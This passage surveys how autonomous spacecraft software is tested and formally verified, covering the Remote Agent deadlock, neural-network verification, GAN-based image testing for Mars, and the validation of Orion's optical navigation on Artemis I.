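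JPL has used combinatorial methods, which it calls high-throughput testing, on MEXEC, autonomy software for the small space telescope ASTERIA. MEXEC plans activities and carries them out according to the spacecraft's current condition. In *A Formal Model for Assurance Case Development and Efficient Testing*, Smith, Feather and Huntsberger (2019) first looked for ways MEXEC could do harm when interacting with operators and other software. For each action, they asked what would happen if it was wrong, missing, too early or too late. They worked through 26 possible interactions in six one-hour meetings with the ASTERIA and MEXEC teams. For example, an operator might send up a set of tasks that was unsafe to carry out in some sequence, and the remedy was to check for unsafe sequences before sending the set.

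The test generator then had to handle sequences of events as well as fixed settings. Suppose two programs can each leave their current mode by either of two routes. That makes four pairs of routes, and the generator looks for valid sequences of events that include all four. In *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020) report that their approach as a whole uncovered potential problems, but they give no count of tests or of faults found, so the trial is little evidence of how well the tests themselves worked. They explain that they could try the approach because the satellite and its experiment were of manageable size, which also made this a fairly easy case.

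On a larger spacecraft, a team may want to test some parts more thoroughly than others. JPL's Testgen tool, described in Tech Briefs, lets testers choose groups of factors, then generates cases that cover every combination within each group. This usually takes seconds, while doing it by hand would take hours.

### Why pixels are poor variables

Covering every pair of pixel values would produce pictures that are nearly useless as tests. If a tester treated each pixel of a 512 by 512 picture as a variable with 256 levels, covering all pairs would take at least 65,536 pictures, which a computer could process easily enough. But most of them would look like static, and the set could include every pair of brightness levels at every two pixels without showing a single rock.

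The finding about six variables doesn't apply to pixels either. An attack like the one on the king penguin photograph can change every pixel slightly, so the failure may involve hundreds of thousands of variables at once.

Comparing pixels is also a bad way to tell whether two tests differ. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, point out that turning a camera slightly shifts everything in the picture, so many pixels change even though the scene is much the same. About 97% of pixels differed on average between two of the street scenes they generated by searching, whether or not the search was designed to produce variety. They instead compared pictures by features that a neural network extracted.

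Scene conditions such as slope, dust and Sun angle make better test variables than pixels because there are fewer of them and each has a recognisable effect on the picture. For example, NIST attributes a fatal crash by a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. A tester can write down those four conditions far more easily than the pixels in the resulting image.

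The choice of variables affects which faults a table is guaranteed to find. The lander's shadow appears in the middle of the picture only when the camera points directly away from the Sun. If the variables are the Sun's two angles and the camera's two angles, the shadow appears there only for certain combinations of all four, and a table of pairs may leave these out. If each angle is tested at only ten widely spaced values, the tests might not include the alignment at all. If the tester instead makes the angle between the camera and the Sun a variable, one value of it is enough to produce the shadow. But few people would think of that variable unless they were already worried about the shadow.

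### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing puts less of this burden on the tester's imagination. The tester supplies a simulator, a definition of failure and a list of things that can go wrong along the way, such as gusts and sensor errors, with the probability of each. A learning program then chooses the disturbances step by step and tries to make the software fail. Engineers developed the method on software that prevents collisions between aircraft. It scores each simulated run roughly as follows:

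$$\text{score} = \sum_t \ln p(x_t) - \text{penalty}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance that the program chose at step $t$. The penalty applies only if the run ends without a failure, and it is smaller when the software came close to failing. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely sequence of disturbances gets the highest score.

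For example, suppose a landing takes 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of a gust, and fails if there are three gusts in a row. Random testing would produce this failure about once in 56,000 landings. A program designed only to cause a crash could choose a gust at every step, but that landing scores −92.1 because such weather is so unlikely. A landing with just three gusts, all in a row, scores −14.0, so the learning program chooses it instead. Engineers learn much more from this failure because it is far more likely to happen in a real landing.

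The method works well if two gusts in a row push the lander noticeably off course, because the learning program then receives a smaller penalty, which indicates that it is getting closer to a failure. If the third gust instead triggers a hidden programming error and the first two have no noticeable effect, the program has no such signal to learn from and may do little better than chance. Which failure the method identifies as likeliest also depends on the probabilities the tester supplied. If gusts at the destination tend to come in groups, a different failure may be the likeliest.

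Elaasar and colleagues built JPL's test engine for autonomy software, which combines several of these approaches. It can choose tests at random, by combinations or by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that adaptive stress testing often uses. The team tried it on a prototype for Endurance, a proposed rover mission, and the work led to bug fixes in MEXEC. Testers can use the engine to find failures or to map the conditions in which none occur.

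Other methods sometimes work better than searching. NIST cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues on software for self-driving cars, in which tests covering every combination of values for any three variables found all the listed types of fault. Neither random testing nor a search did so in every experiment.

### Pictures of Mars that nobody took

A search for failures in image software needs a simulator to draw the pictures, and a network may fail on a drawing only because it doesn't look like a photograph. Attaoui and colleagues tried to close this gap with a system called DESIGNATE. They tested a network, developed in a project with ESA, that labels every pixel of a Martian landscape as soil, sand, bedrock or rock:

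1. A search program chooses a position and direction for the rover's camera in a simulated landscape.
2. The simulator produces a map with the correct label for every pixel.
3. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns the map into a realistic picture. A GAN learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones, in this case photographs from Mars.
4. The network under test labels the picture, and the search program compares its labels with the map.
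5. The search program keeps pictures that the network labels badly and that differ from those it has already kept. It then chooses new camera positions by mixing and altering earlier ones, 12 at a time for 100 rounds.

The comparison gives a score between 0 and 1, averaged over the kinds of ground. The score for each kind is the number of pixels with that label in both the network's output and the map, divided by the number with that label in at least one of them. If a rock covers 100 pixels on the map and the network marks 100 pixels as rock, but only 50 of them are correct, the score for rock is 50/150, or 0.33.

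The team also tested a network that labels city streets, which they scored only on how well it found cars. A lower median means that the search found worse failures:

| Pictures | Median score, Mars | Median score, streets |
|---|---|---|
| random camera positions, realistic pictures | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| search, simulator's own pictures | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| search, realistic pictures | 0.49 | 0.77 |

In the Mars tests, the network performed worse on the simulator's own pictures than on realistic ones. The team attributes this to their rather crude Mars simulator, whose pictures caused many mistakes that would not occur in real use. Their street simulator was better, and the network performed better on its pictures than on realistic ones. A tester therefore can't correct for an unrealistic simulator by assuming its results are always too harsh.

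DESIGNATE also needs the map of correct labels, which many simulators can't provide, including PANGU, a leading simulator of planets and asteroids that ESA uses. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) presents ORBIT, a system that replaces the map with several other checks. The most effective one compares the network's labels for a picture with its labels for the mirror image. If the network labels a rock on the left of the picture, it should label the same rock on the right of the mirror image. At least one set of labels must be wrong if the two disagree, but both can be wrong even when they agree. The search may therefore miss the errors of a network that always mistakes smooth bedrock for sand.

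Attaoui and Pastore ran each version of the search ten times and then used the simulator's maps to check how bad the failures were. The mirror search found harder pictures than random generation did, with a median score of 0.44 compared with 0.64. But the network's median score on 966 real photographs from Mars was also 0.44. The worst 5% of those photographs scored 0.01 or less, compared with 0.08 or less for the search's pictures. So the search's pictures were no harder, on the whole, than ordinary photographs. The random pictures were probably too easy, either because of the scenes they showed or because of the way the GAN generated them.

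Pictures that a network labels badly can still be useful for training it. The team retrained the network with different sets of pictures and tested it again on the real photographs:

| Training | Worst 5% score at most | Median | Best quarter score at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| original network | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| more training on the same photographs | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| photographs and random generated pictures | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
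| photographs and pictures from the mirror search | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The search improved the median by only 0.01 over random pictures, but it helped more with the worst cases, which are the most likely to endanger a rover. All three kinds of retraining made the network worse on the photographs it had handled best, so a team that retrains a network can't assume it will still pass its old tests. If a simulator provides no labels, people would also have to label the generated pictures by hand before training on them.

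### When a search finds no failure

A single failure is enough to prove that software breaks a requirement, provided that the case could really occur. For PLATO's guidance software, one set of stars that took 310 milliseconds would have been enough. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the software meets the requirement. Each search tried about a thousand sets out of $1.6 \times 10^{46}$, and Witteck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out slower ones.

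The formula for random tests does not apply to the thousand passes, because the search picked its sets for being difficult. It therefore cannot support the conclusion that fewer than 0.3% of sets are too slow, although the true proportion may well be far lower. For the same reason, the median of 0.44 from the mirror search is not an estimate of how the network would perform on Mars.

A search that finds no faults is more convincing if the same search has found faults elsewhere. A team can plant faults in a copy of the software, as the PLATO team did for its 864 stars, and count how many the search finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, then finding none in the real software is reassuring, at least about the kinds of faults the team thought to plant.

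## Can mathematical proof cover the cases that tests cannot?

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run, because it shows what a program does with a whole set of them at once. The planner with three targets is an easy case. A pass at 90 watt-hours was weak evidence that it would respect the battery at 105, but reading the code settles the question. The program goes through the possible sets of observations and keeps the best one so far that fits the battery:

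1. Before the first pass, the stored plan is empty, so it uses no energy.
2. On each pass, the program either leaves the stored plan alone or replaces it with a set that it has just checked against the battery.
3. If the stored plan fitted the battery before a pass, it therefore still fits afterwards.
4. So the plan fits after the last pass, however many passes there are.

This argument holds for any battery level and any number of targets, so it covers thirty targets with their billion possible sets. It doesn't show that the plan is the most valuable one, which would need a separate proof. It also depends on the program's energy figures being correct. If photographing the crater takes 70 watt-hours instead of 60, the battery can still run flat.

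Pecheur describes two kinds of tool for this work. A theorem prover helps a person build an argument like the one above and checks it. In principle it can handle almost any design, but in 2000 using one took so much skill that only specialists did so, and only on small designs. A model checker runs without guidance. It searches everything a simplified version of the program could do, looking for a violation of a stated rule.

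### Two programs that wait for each other

Model checkers are especially good at finding faults that depend on timing. Suppose two programs on a spacecraft run at the same time. The watcher looks for a message and, if there isn't one, goes to sleep until the next message wakes it. The sender sends one message and waits for a reply. There are three possible orders of events:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
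| message, look | the watcher finds the message and replies |
| look, sleep, message | the message wakes the watcher, which replies |
| look, message, sleep | the watcher goes to sleep although a message has arrived |

In the third case, the message doesn't wake the watcher, because the watcher is not asleep yet. The watcher then goes to sleep until another message arrives, but the sender won't send one until it gets a reply. This is a deadlock, which *Analyzing FreeRTOS Scheduling Behaviors with the Spin Model Checker* (2022) defines as a situation in which no program can take a step.

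A test would rarely find it. If the gap between looking and sleeping lasts ten millionths of a second, and the message can arrive at any moment within a second, the chance of hitting the gap is 1 in 100,000. A model checker finds it at once, because it tries every order:

1. It starts from the initial state, which records where each program has got to and what is in memory.
2. It lists every step that any of the programs could take next, and follows each one to a new state.
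3. It stores the states it has visited, and goes no further when it meets one again.
4. If a state breaks the rule, or no program can move, it reports the sequence of steps that led there.

The third step saves an enormous amount of work. The table compares the number of orders in which programs can take their steps with the number of positions they can be in:

| Programs | Steps in each | Possible orders | Possible positions |
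|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 184,756 | 121 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.6 trillion | 1,331 |
| 10 | 10 | about $2 \times 10^{92}$ | 26 billion |

Even so, each added program multiplies the number of positions, and memory multiplies it again. One counter with 256 values turns 121 states into as many as 30,976. Researchers call this state-space explosion, and it is the main limit on model checking.

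Some model checkers avoid listing every state by handling whole sets of states as logical conditions, such as "the heater is on", which describes a great many states of a spacecraft at once. Pecheur reports that one of these tools, SMV, took less than a minute to process a model with about $10^{50}$ states. The model described a plant for making rocket fuel on Mars, and it suited this method unusually well because every state lay within three steps of the start. For other programs, the logical conditions can grow as unmanageably as the list of states.

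### The Remote Agent

The best-known test of these methods on a spacecraft began before launch. Deep Space 1, which NASA launched in October 1998 to try out new technology, carried the Remote Agent, the first artificial intelligence software to control a NASA spacecraft. Operators gave it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine for 90% of the week, and it worked out the commands itself. *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes its three parts: a planner, an "executive" that carried out the plans, and a program that diagnosed faults.

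The planner had billions of possible inputs. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes each input by 20 quantities, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the length of a turn. The testers chose a few values of each, mostly by intuition. One set of 126 tests covered pairs of these values. Another 119 tests each changed a single value in a case that was known to work, which made it easier to see why a test had failed. One program checked that the planner had produced a plan in time, and another compared the plan with rules that spacecraft engineers had reviewed. Even with these automated checks, a round of 289 tests took nearly six working weeks, more than half of it spent updating the tests after changes to the software.

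The two sets found 88% of the known bugs that produced a wrong plan or no plan. They missed a bug that depended on three quantities at once: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid. Shortly before the experiment, the team also worked out 25 start times at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. These start times were transition zones of the kind Reinholtz and Patel had warned about, and the tests found two more bugs. The planner made no errors in flight.

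The executive did. Two years earlier, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had analysed part of it with a model checker called SPIN. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain that the executive ran several tasks at once. A task that needed the camera on had to lock that condition in a table, so that no other task could switch the camera off. A background program slept until something changed, then woke up and compared the table with the actual state of the spacecraft. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a model of 500 lines and checked two rules:

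- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it stops.

SPIN found five errors. One broke the first rule, because an interruption at the wrong moment could end a task while it was still releasing a lock. Three broke the second rule, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. In one of the three that broke the second rule, the background program checked for changes, found none, and went to sleep just after a change had occurred. The group suggested a "critical section", which prevents any other program from running between checking for changes and going to sleep.

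Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. Building the model had taken about 12 working weeks. The programmers thought testing would probably not have found these errors.

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, 96 million kilometers from Earth, on the morning of 17 May 1999 (Muscettola 2000, *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth*). By seven the next morning the software had met 70% of its objectives, but operators noticed that it had failed to carry out a command. The software's executive had stopped, although the rest of the spacecraft was healthy.

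By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause. One task had checked for a new event and found none. The event arrived before that task went to sleep, so the task missed it, and the task that had sent the event was left waiting for a response. The team wrote a correction, but the mission decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the same timing was very unlikely to recur. On Friday the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario and met the remaining 30% of its objectives.

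This deadlock had never appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a program that has run for 300 hours without failing a 94% chance of lasting another 20, which is about how long the executive ran. But the formula assumes that conditions stay the same. The order in which tasks run depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing, and the testers did not control that order. The flight computer could therefore easily run tasks in an order that had never occurred on the testbed.

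The 1997 analysis had missed the deadlock because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis ended. They had made the same mistake again in a different part of the executive. *Model Checking Programs* classes these faults as programming slips rather than design errors, so a proof about the design would not have exposed them.

On the Friday after the failure, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames group the code without telling them where the fault was. Half of the group picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other half built a small model of those lines over the weekend, and the model checker found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

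The test was not quite blind, because the group knew that the trouble lay in an exchange between the planner and the executive, and members of both halves recognised the pattern from 1997. The result shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, which is easier than finding the same fault without a clue. The slides *JAVA Model Checking* report that a translation of the faulty code still had about $10^{60}$ states, too many to search. Researchers then used runtime analysis, which means watching one run for signs of what could go wrong in others (Havelund, *Using Runtime Analysis to Guide Model Checking of Java Programs*). This revealed a counter that tasks could use without protection. After they also simplified the program, the model checker found the deadlock within 15 seconds.

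### Checking decisions as well as timing

The executive's faults had little to do with artificial intelligence, since any software that runs several tasks at once can have them. Planners are harder to check. Brat and Jonsson, in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, call it "somewhat futile" to try to search everything a planner searches, because engineers build planners to find intricate solutions among enormous numbers of possibilities. They recommend instead checking the planner's description of the spacecraft for flaws such as rules that contradict each other. Pecheur reports that model checkers, applied to a small model of a robot, found several flaws of this kind that testing had not revealed, although the check left out the model's timing information.

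Model checking can also expose gaps in decision rules. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) applies it to a program that controls a satellite. The checks revealed cases in which information changed very fast, such as when a thruster broke again just after a successful repair, and the programmers added plans to handle them. The proof covers only the inputs that the researchers allowed, but they listed these in tables, so a reader can see what the proof assumes without studying the code.

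### Proofs about neural networks

For a neural network there are no rules to read, but it is still possible to calculate limits on its output. Consider a network that looks at two pixels and calls the ground safe if its score $y$ is above zero. It has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

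If the left pixel $x_1$ is 100 and the right pixel $x_2$ is 60, then $h_1$ is 160, $h_2$ is 40 and the score is 80, so the network answers "safe". Now let each pixel change by up to 10 levels. Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest possible value at each stage:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 90 | 110 |
| $x_2$ | 50 | 70 |
| $h_1$ | 140 | 180 |
| $h_2$ | 20 | 60 |
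| $y$ | 140 − 2 × 60 = 20 | 180 − 2 × 20 = 140 |

The score stays above zero, so the network answers "safe" for all 21 × 21 = 441 of these pictures.

If the pixels can change by up to 15 levels, the same calculation gives a lowest score of −10, so it doesn't prove that the answer is always "safe". No picture in this range scores that low, because the calculation combined the smallest $h_1$, which needs a dark left pixel, with the largest $h_2$, which needs a bright one. A verifier can avoid this by splitting the left pixel's range at 100 and treating the halves separately. The score is then at least 20 in one half and at least 5 in the other, which proves that the answer is "safe" throughout. With changes of up to 25 levels, the claim is false, because a left pixel of 125 and a right pixel of 35 give a score of −20.

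A verifier that splits too often brings back the combinatorial explosion. Halving the range of every pixel in a 512 by 512 picture would produce 2^262,144 pieces. Good verifiers therefore calculate tighter limits first and split only where it helps.

When the method works, one set of limits can cover all $3^{262,144}$ variants of the grey wall picture in which each pixel changes by at most one level, which are far too many to test. These include any adversarial example within that range, so the proof holds even against an attacker who knows the network.

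But the guarantee applies only to the pictures around one original. It doesn't show that the network was right about the original, and it doesn't cover a picture of the next rock. If each proof let every pixel vary by 10 levels either way, the number of proofs needed to cover every 512 by 512 picture would have more than 284,000 digits. Small camera movements also change pixels a great deal. One set of problems in an international competition for verifiers covers movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

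### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The competition gives the best available measure of the tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the stated property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Many problems had a time limit of a few minutes or less. The networks varied greatly in size:

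| Network | Internal numbers | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 |
| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet picture classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet-16 picture classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

The tools attempted networks of these sizes, but a large network doesn't always make a problem hard. Some of the 18 problems for VGGNet-16 let only a single pixel change. The transformers are much smaller but use more complicated calculations, and their designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification possible.

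Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to make more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that classify small colour photographs, each tested on 10,000 pictures. One network labelled 83.5% of them correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would keep the correct label if every colour reading changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35.5% would keep the correct label under those changes. A spacecraft team would have to decide whether the stronger guarantees were worth the extra errors on ordinary pictures.

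The verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a very close result may come out differently in practice. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

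### Replacing the camera with a generator

A proof about single pictures doesn't show that a vehicle is safe, because the vehicle's decisions determine what it sees next. A proof of safety would need a mathematical description of every picture the camera could take from every position, and nobody knows how to write one for the real world. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) replace the camera with a neural network that draws pictures from the vehicle's position and a few extra numbers that vary the scene. They join this network to the one that steers the vehicle and to the equations of motion, forming one large network with only a handful of inputs.

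The researchers tried this on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. They described its state by its distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. They divided the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach from each one, given any scene the generator could produce. They found that an aircraft starting anywhere within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line always ends up in a group of 240 cells near the centre and stays there. An earlier method could only narrow this down to 661 cells.

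Their second example was a car that has to brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. They divided its distance and speed into 10,000 cells, and simulations found crashes from 3,463 of them. They then tried to prove that the others were safe, treating one, two or three control steps as a single calculation:

| Steps combined | Cells proved safe | Cells undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6,537 |
| 2 | 384 | 6,153 |
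| 3 | 2,669 | 3,868 |

Analysing one step at a time, the method could not prove that any cell was safe, even for a car 60 metres away and almost stationary. Each cell is 60 centimetres long, and at 0.3 metres per second the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a step. But a car that starts near the edge of a cell may cross into the next one, and the method then has to allow for every position in that cell. After 99 repetitions, it cannot rule out that the car has reached the obstacle. Combining steps reduces the error, but the joined network soon becomes too large to analyse. Letting the car make decisions 5 times a second instead of 20 left only 3.5% of cells undecided, although it made the braking slightly worse.

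The proof covers every picture the generator can draw within the chosen limits, far more than any set of simulated runs could include. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee safety in the real world. As with tests in a simulator, if the generator has never learned to draw a lander's own shadow, the proof does not cover the shadow. The proof also depends on the equations of motion, which for a rover would have to include wheel slip.

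### Four obstacles

In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, Chien (2022) of JPL thinks that proof may offer the best chance of reliable autonomy, because testing and human review become unmanageable as software grows. Yet in most of the autonomous software that Chien surveyed, engineers used only static analysers, which scan code for common mistakes without running it. Chien gives four reasons why space missions have made so little use of proof.

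The first difficulty is that before engineers can prove anything, they need precise descriptions of the software, the language or algorithm it uses, and the rule it should obey. Writing these descriptions takes a lot of work that has little other use, and they can contain mistakes. Each rule about locks fit in one sentence, but a precise rule for recognising a dangerous rock would not.

Representing a spacecraft in terms that the tools accept is difficult. A single plan may involve a camera's direction, a battery's energy, an on-off switch, and clocks that measure time in different units. Engineers often leave some of this out. When the Ames group modeled the Remote Agent deadlock, they replaced an unlimited event counter with one that counted to 2 and started again. They did not prove that every error in the original program would still appear in the model.

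The tractability problem is the same as state-space explosion, in which the number of possible states grows too large to search completely. A search that stops early can still find faults, but it can't show that there are none. One way to reduce the problem is to prove a small onboard checker correct instead of the whole planner.

Finally, proof takes expertise, both in using the tools and in knowing which details to leave out. World-class specialists analyzed timing faults in the Curiosity rover's software, and few missions have access to such people.

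### Does it help that AI can write proofs?

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that a separate program checks step by step. An engineer doesn't need to trust the AI system, only the checker and the statement that was proved. This ought to help most by reducing the need for expertise, since guiding a theorem prover was the part that required specialists.

The 2026 competition offers some evidence that AI can replace specialist labour, though in building a verifier rather than writing proofs. Two people at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Eight other tools had wrong answers or missing counterexamples, but Vibecheck had neither. One of the two builders, Stanley Bak, had worked on verifiers for years and is a co-author of the study with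 generated pictures, so the result doesn't show what an engineer without that background could do.

AI-written proofs could also make verification more tractable where a program has a regular structure. The four-step argument about the battery covers any number of targets, whereas a model checker would have to examine each number of targets separately. Pecheur points out that a property that holds for four components may fail for five. A theorem prover can also express geometry, time and energy together, so proofs that take less effort to write would reduce the need to leave things out. Neither advantage helps much with a network that interprets pictures, because its millions of internal numbers follow no pattern that a short argument could use. If an AI system makes a mistake when translating the flight code into the prover's language, the result may also be a valid proof about a different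 program.

Proof helps least with specification, because a proof checker cannot determine whether engineers chose the right rule. Even a correct proof that AutoNav always obeyed its slope limit would not have got Opportunity up the slope of loose soil.

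## How have space missions tested their autonomous software?

When the Remote Agent stopped unexpectedly in 1999, Deep Space 1 came to no harm, because the rest of the spacecraft kept working. Later missions have planned for surprises of this kind. Engineers test the software on as many cases as they can afford, then arrange the mission so that an untested case is unlikely to do much damage:

| System | What it decides | Main tests | What limits the harm |
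|---|---|---|---|
| Orion optical navigation | where the capsule is | thousands of synthetic pictures | it is a backup, and engineers checked it in flight first |
| DIMES | how fast a Mars lander is drifting sideways | helicopter flights and simulated descents | it can give no answer |
| AEGIS | which rock a rover should examine | pictures of Mars and a rover in a sandbox | a poor choice costs one observation |
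| Autonomous Sciencecraft | what a satellite should observe next | normal, faulty and extreme scenarios | several layers enforce the same safety rules |
| Perseverance planner | when a rover works and sleeps | about a year of real operations data | a rover can usually stop and wait for Earth |

### Orion's backup navigation

NASA's Orion capsule normally relies on tracking from Earth to know where it is. If it loses contact for good, a program called OpNav has to work out its position from pictures of the Earth or the Moon:

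1. Orion turns to point a fixed camera at the Earth or the Moon, and the camera takes a picture every 30 seconds.
2. OpNav looks for the limb, the sunlit edge of the disc, and locates it to within a fraction of a pixel.
3. It fits the outline of a slightly flattened sphere to the limb. The position of the outline gives the direction, and its size gives the distance.
4. A navigation filter, which combines many uncertain measurements, uses these results to update its estimate of Orion's position and speed.

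For a perfect sphere of radius $R$ whose disc has an angular diameter $A$, the distance $\rho$ is:

$$\rho = \frac{R}{\sin(A/2)}$$

From 250,000 km away, the Moon is only about 100 pixels wide in OpNav's camera. Measuring it one pixel too narrow would make Orion's estimated distance from the Moon about 2,500 km too large. At half the distance, the same mistake would cause only a quarter of that error.

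Prokop (2021), in *Orion Optical Navigation*, reports that the team wrote 35,400 lines of code to test OpNav's 8,800 lines. They had planned to write twice as much test code as program code but wrote four times as much. Of the 21,322 test cases, 2,769 tested small pieces of the program separately, 16,618 covered normal conditions and 1,935 covered abnormal ones.

People also read the code line by line and found 49 major problems and 305 minor ones. Five formal reviews of the plans, requirements, design and tests found 12 major problems in total. According to Prokop, automatic code scanners could not detect what was missing from the program, so the team valued inspections by the right people.

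### How the team chose the pictures

OpNav's testers had few real pictures to work with, because hardly any pictures from space come with an accurate record of where the camera was. Without that record, a tester can't tell whether the calculated distance is right. Holt, D'Souza and Saley explain in *Orion Optical Navigation Progress Toward Exploration Mission 1* that the team therefore relied mainly on EDGE, a NASA graphics program that draws the Moon from measurements of its terrain. The testers knew the correct answer for every picture EDGE drew.

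Johanning and D'Souza (2018), in *Testing of the Orion Optical Navigation Image Processing Algorithms*, describe three sets of pictures:

- The nominal, or normal, pictures show the Earth and Moon as they should look along the planned route of Orion's first flight to the Moon. There were eventually 3,382 of these.
- To make the off-nominal pictures, testers altered nominal ones, for example by overexposing them, putting a solar panel in view or imitating radiation damage. There were eventually 2,299.
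- The live-sky pictures are real photographs of the Moon that the team took from the ground.

Some synthetic pictures were deliberately difficult, such as those with only a narrow crescent Moon for OpNav to measure. In another test, the team pointed a real camera at a high-resolution screen, which let them check the electronics along with the software.

The testers did not allow any measurement outside the permitted error, but Prokop notes that they preferred that OpNav give no measurement rather than an inaccurate one. The correct output for a badly damaged picture could therefore be no measurement.

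### Why 3,382 passes do not prove a failure rate below 0.1%

Supporting a failure probability below 0.1% would take 2,995 independent, random tests without a failure. OpNav had more nominal pictures than that, but they weren't independent and random because the team chose them to follow a planned route.

Pictures from neighbouring points on the route show nearly the same crescent in nearly the same light, so they provide much less evidence than independent tests would. A capsule that has lost contact may also be off its planned route, for instance if the fault that cut off contact also cut short an engine burn.

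Even with the off-nominal pictures included, the pass rate doesn't estimate how often OpNav will succeed in space. Those pictures make up 40% of the combined collection, but presumably a much smaller share of pictures in flight will contain stray light or a solar panel. The off-nominal tests are still useful because they show how the program responds to particular problems.

The synthetic pictures also shared any mistakes in EDGE, and more pictures from the same program would have repeated the same assumptions. The atmosphere was a particular worry because it blurs the edge of the Earth. Johanning and D'Souza wrote in 2018 that there were no good, usable models of its effects.

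### What the Artemis flights have shown

Orion first carried its optical navigation system, OpNav, around the Moon on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in late 2022. *Demonstration of the Orion Optical Navigation System on Artemis I* (Inman, 2024) describes how NASA completed the validation during the flight. Engineers had OpNav measure the Earth and then the Moon, and compared its estimate of Orion's position with ground tracking. They certified the system only after the estimate and the tracking agreed within a limit they had set beforehand. From then on, OpNav would have taken over automatically if Orion had lost contact with the ground.

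Orion ran 26 of these measuring sessions, six of the Earth and twenty of the Moon. Inman reports that OpNav processed every picture, but the resulting measurements can still be inaccurate. *Artemis I Optical Navigation System Performance*, by Inman, Holt and colleagues, compares the measurements with the best reconstruction of Orion's path. The comparison leaves out three sessions because of incomplete data or known errors in the tracking.

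The Moon measurements agreed well with the predictions. In the first Moon session, the average error in the Moon's apparent radius was about a quarter of a pixel. From about 250,000 km away, this corresponds to a distance error of about 1,300 km. The error was within the expected limits, which allowed for mountains and valleys along the Moon's edge.

The Earth measurements were worse than predicted. OpNav finds the edge of the visible atmosphere, not of the ground, so its designers had to add the atmosphere's height to the Earth's radius. They had chosen 35 km as a reasonable guess, but the height appeared to be about 25 km in the flight pictures. Because the radius OpNav used was about 10 km too large, it overestimated Orion's distance from the Earth by about 230 km when the spacecraft was 149,000 km away.

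Holt and colleagues had listed this setting among those the synthetic pictures would help to check, but the tests did not reveal the error, perhaps partly because the team had so few real pictures of the Earth for comparison. The navigation filter limited the error's effect because its designers had included an adjustment for steady measurement errors. By the end of the first two Earth sessions, the filter was correcting the Earth's apparent radius by about 12 km. When Inman and colleagues reprocessed the pictures with the 25 km figure, the errors became much smaller.

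Inman calls the exposure times in the preflight tables "only an educated guess", because nobody could try the camera in space beforehand. Bright clouds and the Antarctic ice sheet badly overexposed the first Earth pictures. OpNav's feedback loop, which shortened the exposure when the limb was too bright, reduced it from 200 millionths of a second to the camera's minimum of one millionth. The loop then alternated between one and 50 millionths, which changed the measured radius by nearly half a pixel. Closer to the Moon, the light was so different that the tables were no longer valid, and engineers had to find a new way to work out exposure times.

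Before each session, OpNav calibrated its camera on pictures of stars. One calibration failed because a cluster of bright pixels, probably from a radiation strike, looked like a star. The false star fitted so poorly with the others that the program rejected the whole calibration. The team has since changed the software to discard such a point and keep the rest. The failure occurred even though the off-nominal tests had included radiation damage, so testing one example may reveal little about other cases of the same kind.

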